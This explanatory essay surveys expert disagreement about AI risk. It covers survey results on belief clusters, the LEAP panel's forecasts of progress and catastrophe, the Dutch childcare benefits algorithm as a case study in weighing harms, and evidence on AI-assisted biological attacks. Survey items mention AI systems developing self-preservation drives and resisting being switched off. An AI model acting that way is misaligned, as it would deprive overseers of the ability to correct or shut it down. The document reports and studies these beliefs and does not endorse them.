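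Field describes two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also prefer to build AGI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

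The average ratings by role were:

| Statement, paraphrased | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too distant to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
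| We can always switch off a misbehaving AI | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differ from the other two groups, who mostly agree with each other, but the size of the gap varies widely by question. Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.64 points on whether people can always switch an AI off, but by only 0.36 on whether it will develop a drive to preserve itself. The disagreement seems to be more about whether humans will stay in control than about whether AIs will have troublesome drives.

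These averages are weak evidence about safety researchers in general, because few took part and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field carried out the study. The group made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten people, and probably only seven of them rated the statements, since every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh.

The clusters are looser than their names suggest. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, a threshold at which one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people also combine views from both sides. Some 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, yet 77% wanted technical researchers to be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. In a larger survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O’Donovan and colleagues summarise,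 the largest group, at 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

### Does familiarity cause concern?

Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. Another was "scalable oversight", ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew it, 15% thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

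Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks was modest, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and some make it their job. The safety researchers in the sample are both familiar with the research and concerned, and in such a small survey they could produce much of the correlation by themselves.

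Field found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts. By the same reasoning, a sceptic could conclude, with about as much justification, that alarm comes from not understanding how the systems work.

To separate cause from effect, Field included a small experiment in which participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but not enough to establish an effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment would probably have missed anything but a large change. It also tested only the effect of about five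 minutes of reading, which is a poor substitute for knowing a field.

The AI Impacts data suggest that familiarity has little effect, if any. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, and AI Impacts reports that those who had thought a lot about them gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. People can think about a subject without knowing its technical vocabulary, but if learning the arguments strongly increased concern, these groups would probably differ more. Most likely, concerned people seek out safety research, and reading it makes some of them a little more concerned.

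Some sceptics in Field's survey had also just read a warning and rejected the kind of argument it made. "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", one wrote. Another objected to extrapolating from a trend line. Field relates the divide to the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophical approaches. The engineering approach starts from problems in existing systems, while the philosophical approach reasons about the limits of very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that today's systems could not carry out. People who take the engineering approach could know the safety literature well and still be unpersuaded until someone demonstrated the problem in a working system.

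## Whether experts in different fields make different forecasts

Experts who want to see a problem in a working system may still expect much the same future as experts who accept an argument from principle. To find out whether fields expect different futures, researchers need to ask enough people from each field the same precise questions. The best attempt so far is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run roughly monthly since June 2025. In the early results, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers made much the same forecasts about AI progress, although individuals disagreed widely.

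### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted the people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys:

| Group | Whom the institute mainly invited | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | highly cited AI researchers and authors of top-rated conference papers | 76 |
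| Economists | highly cited authors on AI and technology, members of a standing US panel of economists, people at economics conferences on AI | 68 |
| Industry staff | contributors to leading AI models, employees of well-funded AI companies | 76 |
| Policy researchers | research staff at institutions prominent in AI policy | 119 |

For comparison, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy, and explain their forecasts in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

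These groups only partly correspond to disciplines. The institute classifies experts by where they work when they join, so a computer scientist who has left a university for an AI company counts as industry staff. Comparing the computer scientists with the industry staff therefore mostly means comparing people by employer.

Few of the people on the institute's lists took part. Of 1,640 industry staff, 57 completed a survey, compared with 96 of 881 policy researchers. To correct for this, Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers so that the panel resembled the original lists in, among other traits, age, experience, employment at top AI companies and connection to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good. They counted anyone who works on AI safety or existential risk as connected to the movement. This group made up 28% of respondents but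 14% of the people on the lists. Cutting the group's weight by about half barely changed the headline forecasts, so its members were probably not all clustered at one end of the range of forecasts.

### Small gaps between fields, large gaps between people

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts in which a higher number clearly meant either faster or slower AI progress. The topics included driverless taxis, hard mathematics problems and the share of working hours in which people would use AI. The four groups form six pairs, so the team made 408 comparisons, each testing whether members of one group tended to give higher numbers than members of the other. The difference was statistically significant in only 32 of them, or 7.8%.

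At a 5% significance threshold, about 20 of the 408 comparisons would be significant by chance even if the groups did not differ. The actual count is somewhat higher, but the comparisons are not independent. Someone who expects many driverless taxis in 2027 will usually expect many in 2030 too, so one chance difference can produce several significant results. Economists were not systematically more sceptical about progress than the others, and industry staff were not systematically more optimistic.

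A small gap could still have gone unnoticed because the groups are small. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 industry staff, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. With 60 people in each of two groups, a difference is significant only if members of one group give the higher number in about 60% of all possible pairings. For comparison, the median expert expected people to use generative AI in 18% of American working hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. A test with groups of 60 would detect a gap that large between two fields about three times in four. The results therefore make large, consistent gaps between fields unlikely, but they do not show that the fields agree.

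Individual experts differed much more than fields did. For many questions, experts gave low, central and high forecasts, from which the team estimated each person's uncertainty. Disagreement between people made up 51% of the total variation, and the average uncertainty within each person's own forecast made up the rest. On working hours, for example, a quarter of experts expected 9% or less and another quarter expected 30% or more. Since the fields gave such similar answers, most of this disagreement must have been between people in the same field.

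This counts against one version of the incentives explanation, that working for an AI company makes people expect faster progress. But it isn't a strong test, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Those companies' chief executives have publicly predicted much faster progress than the median expert, and the most enthusiastic employees may have been too busy to take part.

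The way the institute asks its questions may also narrow the gaps between fields. Everyone sees the same background data and the same rules for deciding what happened, which stops people from using one word for different things and gives them a common starting number. An economist and a computer scientist who agree under these conditions might still describe the future differently without this shared information.

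### The groups that LEAP does not separate

LEAP has no separate group for ethics researchers, alignment researchers or security specialists, so its results cannot be used to compare the two sides of the best-known dispute. Both sides are probably represented among the policy researchers, who include staff of AI Now and the Data & Society Research Institute, which study the social effects of AI, and of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. If the two sides gave opposite answers, the group's median could still be close to those of the other groups. The panel's designers are also a mixed group. The paper's co-authors include Arvind Narayanan, who criticised the pause letter in 2023, and Florian Tramèr, who works on the security of machine learning.

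The 408 comparisons also cover forecasts of AI progress rather than harm. People can agree about how many taxis will drive themselves and still disagree about whether AI will kill anyone. In an earlier forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts differed widely on the risk of extinction. A separate study looks at economists in more detail.

### What the panel expects to go wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about severe risks from AI in its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports the results, puts the median expert's probability that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 at 62%. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the event, if it happens, will come by 2035. They most often expected the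 cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often mentioned transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

Another question concerned a far larger catastrophe related to AI, one that kills over 10% of humanity within five years. Experts gave separate probabilities for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These were the median forecasts:

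| Catastrophe by the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without a scenario, the experts forecast 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

Two people can accept every number in the table, and agree on how dangerous any given kind of AI is, yet give very different estimates of the risk. Someone who expects slow progress and considers only the years to 2030 would estimate 0.08%, while someone who expects rapid progress and considers the whole century would estimate 10%, which is 125 times as high. Looking further ahead raises the estimate at least tenfold in either scenario, and a faster pace raises the estimate for 2100 fivefold. Time horizon and expected pace could therefore explain a large part of the public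 dispute, if the people in it differ on both.

Experts' written reasons suggest why the pace of AI progress matters so much to them. Optimists and pessimists both thought rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, since some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective laws first. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe on this scale this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

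Experts also expected other harms to be worse if AI progress is rapid. The median expert expected Americans to report $70 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. With rapid progress, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Fraud, repression and mass death are often the concerns of different communities, but these experts expected rapid progress to increase all three.

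The institute's summary gives these risk forecasts only for experts as a whole, not separately for economists, computer scientists or the other groups. It therefore does not show whether the close agreement between fields in 2025 extends to forecasts of catastrophe.

Experts who made identical forecasts could still rank the risks differently. The median expert gives the smaller event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and the catastrophe a 2% chance. But the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, so even a 2% chance amounts to over 16 million expected deaths. Someone who wants to prevent the most likely disaster would begin with infrastructure and cyberattacks, while someone who ranks by expected deaths might begin with the catastrophe. LEAP's questions did not cover which risk deserves more money or whether anyone knows how to reduce either.

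### Nine months of changing forecasts

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals change their minds. Its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the previous summer about how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of those who took both surveys. Experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, as one would expect if both were learning from the same events.

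Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median date, assuming that happens, was 2050. AGI here means a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superforecasters had expected slightly less progress than experts in 2025, but now gave a slightly earlier date, 2047.

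Experts expected AI to have a large effect, and 58% thought its overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 42% of the public. However, 68% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked the LEAP panel what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. They reported the average expert's answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress, and it is one of the panel's most quoted results. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the answer is a forecast of a vote rather than a probability. For example, an expert might see a 30% chance of rapid progress, which 90% of the panel would recognise, and a 70% chance of slower progress, which 5% would still call rapid. The average of those votes is about 30%, but the most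 likely vote is 5%, and either would be a reasonable answer to the question. The institute later corrected its wording.

### Early results, and the Riemann hypothesis

Several of the panel's forecasts about AI abilities soon proved too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though the test had only 15 problems, so that meant five correct answers. In spring 2026, experts forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the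 survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

Different types of experts, superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar forecasts of how likely AI is to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In August and September 2025, the experts' median probability was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more.

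Many who gave high forecasts cited a statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Others distrusted company announcements, or noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Some thought that current models could recombine known techniques but would never produce a deep new idea. They disagreed partly about what counts as good evidence, and since the groups' answers were so similar, this disagreement must have been mostly between people in the same field.

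AI progress overtook all three medians within 15 months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem on the motion of fluids (Computational Complexity, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs checked it before the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct.

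Alpöge says he found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). By his account, he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report of months of repeated, expert-guided work with the model. This is substantial help in the ordinary sense, even if one would not say that the AI solved the problem alone.

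Forecasters who gave low numbers did not always doubt AI. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many of these forecasters thought this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible dates.

Taken at face value, the event gives the 10% forecast for 2027 a Brier score of 0.81, where 1 is the worst possible, and the 60% forecast for 2040 a score of 0.16. Experts thought AI would probably succeed, but much later. One surprise would prove little, since events given 10% odds should happen one time in ten. But the misses on programming and mathematics were in the same direction, and the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier AI tests.

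The panel made its catastrophe forecasts before either proof. Its numbers imply a higher risk of catastrophe for anyone who now considers the rapid scenario more likely. The proofs provide little evidence on whether the numbers within each scenario are right, because those depend on how people use AI and how well governments respond. Every group on the panel had given similar odds on the Millennium problems, so their agreement did not protect against a shared error.

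## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and three ways to count harm

People can agree on what happened and still disagree about how bad the harm was. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a test case for this because official inquiries have established most of the facts. The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay large sums, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The case has become a standard example of algorithmic discrimination, although an algorithm caused only part of the harm.

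### What the model did

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare in advance and calculates the exact amount afterwards, so parents sometimes have to pay some back. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority ran a "risk classification model" every month before paying benefits. The model scored new claims for childcare and housing benefit, and changes to existing claims, by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials then checked the highest-scoring claims by hand. As the State Secretary for Finance (2022) told parliament, the model never determined whether someone was entitled to a benefit.

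Nationality affected the score in two ways. One indicator was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without it scored higher. Another was the age of a person's citizen service number, included to show how long they had been in the Netherlands. The State Secretary pointed out that foreign nationality could never lead to selection by itself. This is a weak defence, because it could still lead to selection in combination with other factors. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found no objective justification for using nationality this way and considered it discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it as racial profiling.

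The model disproportionately selected single, poor and non-Dutch people. According to an official breakdown, *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, 23% of the selected childcare claimants had a partner, compared with 86% of all claimants. The selected claimants' average welfare payment was €1,172, compared with €123 for all claimants.

The benefits agency's January 2024 analysis, *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, covers the 26,054 childcare claims that the model selected from 2014 to 2019. Officials stopped the benefit in 39% of cases, reduced it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%. The average benefit fell by €4,488, from €9,971. Some of these cuts were presumably correct.

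### What the law and officials did

Most of the damage to families came from what happened after a check. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own contribution was enough for officials to reclaim the whole benefit. Anyone they had labelled a fraudster who owed more than €3,000 automatically received a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and lost the right to repay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

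The rules made the same mistake more expensive for poor families, and removing the model's bias would not have changed that. The state covered up to 96% of childcare costs for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. If childcare cost €10,000 a year, full repayment could come to €9,600 for a poor family and about €3,300 for a rich one.

Of the childcare claimants the model selected, the government had recognised 4,451 as victims of the scandal by January 2024. By the end of 2025, it had recognised 43,753 parents in all. The model's monthly selection probably reached little more than a tenth of the victims, though this share is approximate because the dates differ. Its scores may have affected others, because officials also used them to investigate organised fraud.

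An official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), compared 1,200 claims selected by the model with 1,200 from other kinds of checks and found no sign that officials treated people more harshly if the model had selected them. Among childcare claimants, excluding a group chosen because they were victims, 146 of 500 from the model and 145 of 500 from the other checks were recognised victims. Amnesty writes that selection immediately suspended payments, but according to the study this applied only to new claims, and people with existing claims kept receiving the old amount during the check.

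The study has weaknesses. The agency's own staff recorded the data, although two outside professors reviewed the work. Both samples contained equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and raised claims, so the study could not show whether the model led to more stopped benefits. The comparison group for housing benefit was also unsuitable. Still, the evidence suggests that the model influenced whom officials checked, while the rules and the officials determined how severe the consequences were. Without the model, the same rules would probably still have ruined most of these families.

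### The families and the cost of repair

Families fell into debt and lost jobs and homes, and many parents became ill or divorced. Some of their children went into care. In September 2026, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that a promised review of all those children's care files would not go ahead for now. Two months later, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a parliamentary question by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026).

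The number of victims is still in dispute. The State Secretary's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), lists 69,577 applicants, of whom 43,753 have been recognised as victims. Nearly 15,000 of those recognised failed a quick first assessment and succeeded only at a fuller one. But Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that seven people close to the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said nobody could give a sound number without reassessing every file.

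By the end of 2025, the state had spent about €6.9 billion on the recovery operation, according to the parliamentary finance committee's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Just over €1.7 billion of this was basic compensation. The operation also covers debts, further damages, help from municipalities, and payments to children and former partners. The total budget was €11.3 billion in March 2026. According to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, it is heading towards €12 billion.

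These sums are a poor measure of the harm. The compensation formula includes 25% of the amount a parent lost, plus €500 for every half-year the problems lasted, but every recognised parent receives at least €30,000. About 60% received exactly that, so for most families the payment shows that the state wronged them but not how much they lost.

### Adding up the losses

Is a scandal like this worse than a larger loss that everyone shares? Suppose 40,000 families with incomes of €20,000 a year each have to repay €25,000 that was rightfully theirs, a total loss of €1 billion. Suppose also that a faulty billing system overcharges 8 million households by €200 each, a total loss of €1.6 billion. These figures are invented, although the first set is roughly the size of the scandal.

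An aggregate-welfare view adds up losses across people, whoever they are. If one measures welfare in money, the billing error is worse, even though hardly anyone loses their home over €200.

Most defenders of aggregation would count evictions and illness as well as money, and would expect a loss of €25,000 to do more than 125 times the damage of a loss of €200. They would also count gains. The money that parents repaid went to the Treasury, so in a strict sum of euros the loss and the gain cancel, as they do in the billing error if the company keeps the money. The ranking then depends mostly on the value one puts on harms such as an eviction or a child being taken into care. To compare such harms, some expert panels place deaths, financial losses and rights violations on one severity scale.

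The standard objection to aggregation is that it permits sacrificing a few people for the benefit of many. If falsely accusing 40,000 families deterred enough fraud to save every taxpayer a few hundred euros, the total benefit could outweigh the harm. A defender can answer that the total should also include the government's loss of public trust. That is probably true, but whether the accusations were wrong would still depend on the figures, and many people think that knowingly accusing the innocent would be wrong whatever the figures were.

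Aggregation is the usual starting point for cost-benefit analysis in economics, and it is influential in effective altruism. It also supports Bostrom's argument for prioritizing the prevention of extinction, because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from existing.

### Giving more weight to the worse off

A distributive view gives extra weight to the losses of people who are worse off, or to gaps between groups. One simple way to do the first is to multiply each loss by a priority weight:

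weight = (typical income ÷ the person's income)^e

The exponent e sets how much extra weight poorer people get. At 0, everyone counts the same. At 1, a euro lost by someone on half the typical income counts double. If the typical income is €40,000, and the overcharged households all have that income, the example works out as follows:

| Exponent | Weight for a family on €20,000 | Weighted loss of the 40,000 families | Weighted loss of the 8 million households |
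|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | €1.00 billion | €1.60 billion |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | €1.41 billion | €1.60 billion |
| 1 | 2 | €2.00 billion | €1.60 billion |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | €2.46 billion | €1.60 billion |

The ranking of the two harms reverses at an exponent of about 0.68, so exponents of 0.5 and 1 give opposite results. This dependence on the chosen weights is the main weakness of the approach, because the facts of the case can't determine which weights to choose.

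Economists consider more than totals, and have worked with such weights for decades. Anthony Atkinson built a similar parameter into his measure of inequality in 1970, and the British Treasury's *Green Book*, a manual for appraising public spending, uses an exponent of 1.3. Its reason is that an extra pound adds less to the welfare of someone who already has a lot, so the weights correct the aggregate view rather than reject it. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a stronger position, the priority view, which holds that a harm to someone badly off matters more than an equal loss of welfare to someone better off.

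Fairness researchers more often look at gaps between groups, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they compared error rates by skin colour and gender. In the Dutch case, the gap would be how much more often officials checked single parents, people on welfare and foreigners. But gaps alone are an incomplete measure, because officials could have closed this one without helping anyone, by harassing more married Dutch parents.

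### Wrongs that other people's gains do not cancel

On a rights-based view, discrimination and the denial of due process are wrongs in themselves, and benefits to others do not cancel them. The scandal is therefore worse than the billing error, whatever the total losses, provided that the company made an honest mistake and gives customers a fair way to contest it. The size of the loss matters for compensation, but not for whether the state wronged someone.

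The people who lost no money show how much this view differs from the other two. Officials left the benefit unchanged in 7,866 of the childcare claims that the model selected. A foreign parent who made one of these claims might have suffered only some delay and worry, which would add little to a sum of losses, weighted or not. But the state still discriminated if nationality raised that parent's score enough to cause the check. Amnesty International therefore called for compensation for the discrimination itself. As of December 2024, the government had not decided whether to compensate people for its use of the model.

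Due process failed as well. The officials who checked a claim could not see why it had a high score, so they could not have explained it to the parents. In the recovery operation, courts had ordered the recovery agency 17,937 times by the end of 2025 to make a decision by a certain date, and it had missed the deadline 14,083 times.

The EU AI Act lists the protection of fundamental rights among its purposes, alongside health and safety. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile people, so the defence that officials made the final decision would not have been enough for an exemption.

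AI ethics researchers often consider both people's rights and how benefits and harms are distributed. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Renee Shelby and colleagues, sorts harms into five kinds: demeaning portrayals of groups, unfair allocation of resources, worse service for some groups, harms between individuals, and damage to society. The scandal involved at least three of them, since the model treated foreigners as more likely to be at fault, families lost money they needed, and citizens had reason to trust the state less. The taxonomy makes it harder to overlook harms that can't be measured in money, but it doesn't rank the five kinds, so someone deciding where to spend a limited budget would need another principle.

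A rights-based view also gives little guidance when rights conflict, as privacy and freedom from discrimination can. An auditor usually needs to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a model discriminates by ethnicity, but privacy law restricts collecting that information.

It is just as hard to say what rights require when an action only puts them at risk. According to the 2024 study, the agency can't check every claim by hand, so it needs some way to select them. Any method will expose some innocent people to the risk of a wrongful accusation, and a simple rule against violating rights does not set how low that risk must be. The AI Act's definition of risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, as expected harm does.

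Alignment researchers also argue from rights. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind considered human rights as a possible basis for the values AI systems should follow, because people with very different moral beliefs can support those rights. In 2023, Anthropic published principles for training its Claude models, some of which it drew from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence made public support a condition for lifting the ban, which suggests that its signers would not accept superintelligence without the public's consent, even if the expected benefits outweighed the expected harms. But no government can ask for everyone's consent to every small danger, so even people who argue from rights have to decide how likely a disaster must be before consent is necessary.

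## How experts weigh the rare catastrophe of an AI-assisted biological attack

Some experts fear that AI will help a terrorist or a small group make a dangerous virus and start an epidemic. Nobody is publicly known to have done this. Almost everyone agrees that a deliberate epidemic would be terrible, so experts mostly dispute how likely one is and whether a danger with no known victims should rank above harms that already affect many people. The 2023 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers showed that the fear extends beyond a fringe.

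### A common harm and a rare one

Suppose that harm A, such as unfair decisions by credit software, costs a million people $2,000 each a year. Harm B, an AI-assisted epidemic, has a probability p each year of killing 10 million people. Comparing them in money requires a value of a statistical life, the amount cost-benefit analysts assign to preventing one expected death, which is about $10 million in the United States.

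- Harm A costs 1 million × $2,000 = $2 billion a year.
- Harm B has an expected cost of p × 10 million × $10 million = p × $100 trillion a year.

B therefore ranks above A whenever p exceeds 0.002% a year, or 1 in 50,000. Someone who accepts the other figures can put A first only if they are very confident that the attack won't happen. People who give priority to rights or to the worst off may reject the comparison, because it only adds up losses. Discounting would not change the comparison, since both harms are yearly.

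The useful question about each kind of evidence is then whether it can show which side of 0.002% the true probability is on.

### Fifty years of small attacks

Terrorists have rarely used biological agents and have killed few people with them. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States caused any deaths, killing five people. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019. Even determined groups have failed, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried several times in the 1990s to spread a toxin (*Emerging and re-emerging infectious diseases*).

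This is good evidence that a typical attack kills few people, but it is almost useless for deciding whether p is above 0.002%. If the true probability of a vast epidemic were 1% a year, 500 times the threshold, there would still be a 60% chance of seeing none in 50 years. Concluding with 95% confidence from history alone that p is below 0.002% would require about 150,000 years without such an attack.

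History is also a poor guide if earlier attackers failed because they lacked expertise that a chatbot could supply. AI may change much less if attacks are rare mainly because very few people want to kill at random and are also patient and organised enough to try.

### Capability tests and company thresholds

AI companies look for warning signs in the models themselves. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, as a precaution, but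 not the higher one. It describes the catastrophic risk that remains after safeguards as "low, but still not negligible".

The company relied on both automated tests and human judges. On a test of practical virology, the model scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. Biology experts who worked with it rated its usefulness at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert a meaningful amount of time. No expert gave it a 4, the score for a world-leading specialist.

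Test scores were more informative when models did worse than experts. Such models were unlikely to be much help to an attacker, so a low score could rule out the danger. Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI policy, wrote for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that models now beat experts on most of these tests. A high score can't rule out the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is real either.

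Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on how the company words it. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the higher threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covered the company's August risk report, the threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" such attackers. Anthropic had changed it to AI that could "functionally substitute" for rare expertise, so a model that exceeded the old threshold could fall below the new one.

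Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. None of the plans that teams produced with the model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it, and doubted that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

Even perfect tests of this kind could not determine p. They measure what a model can do, but p also depends on how many people want to start an epidemic, how many of them would succeed outside a test, and how far the disease would spread.

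### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI helps people in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on standard tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

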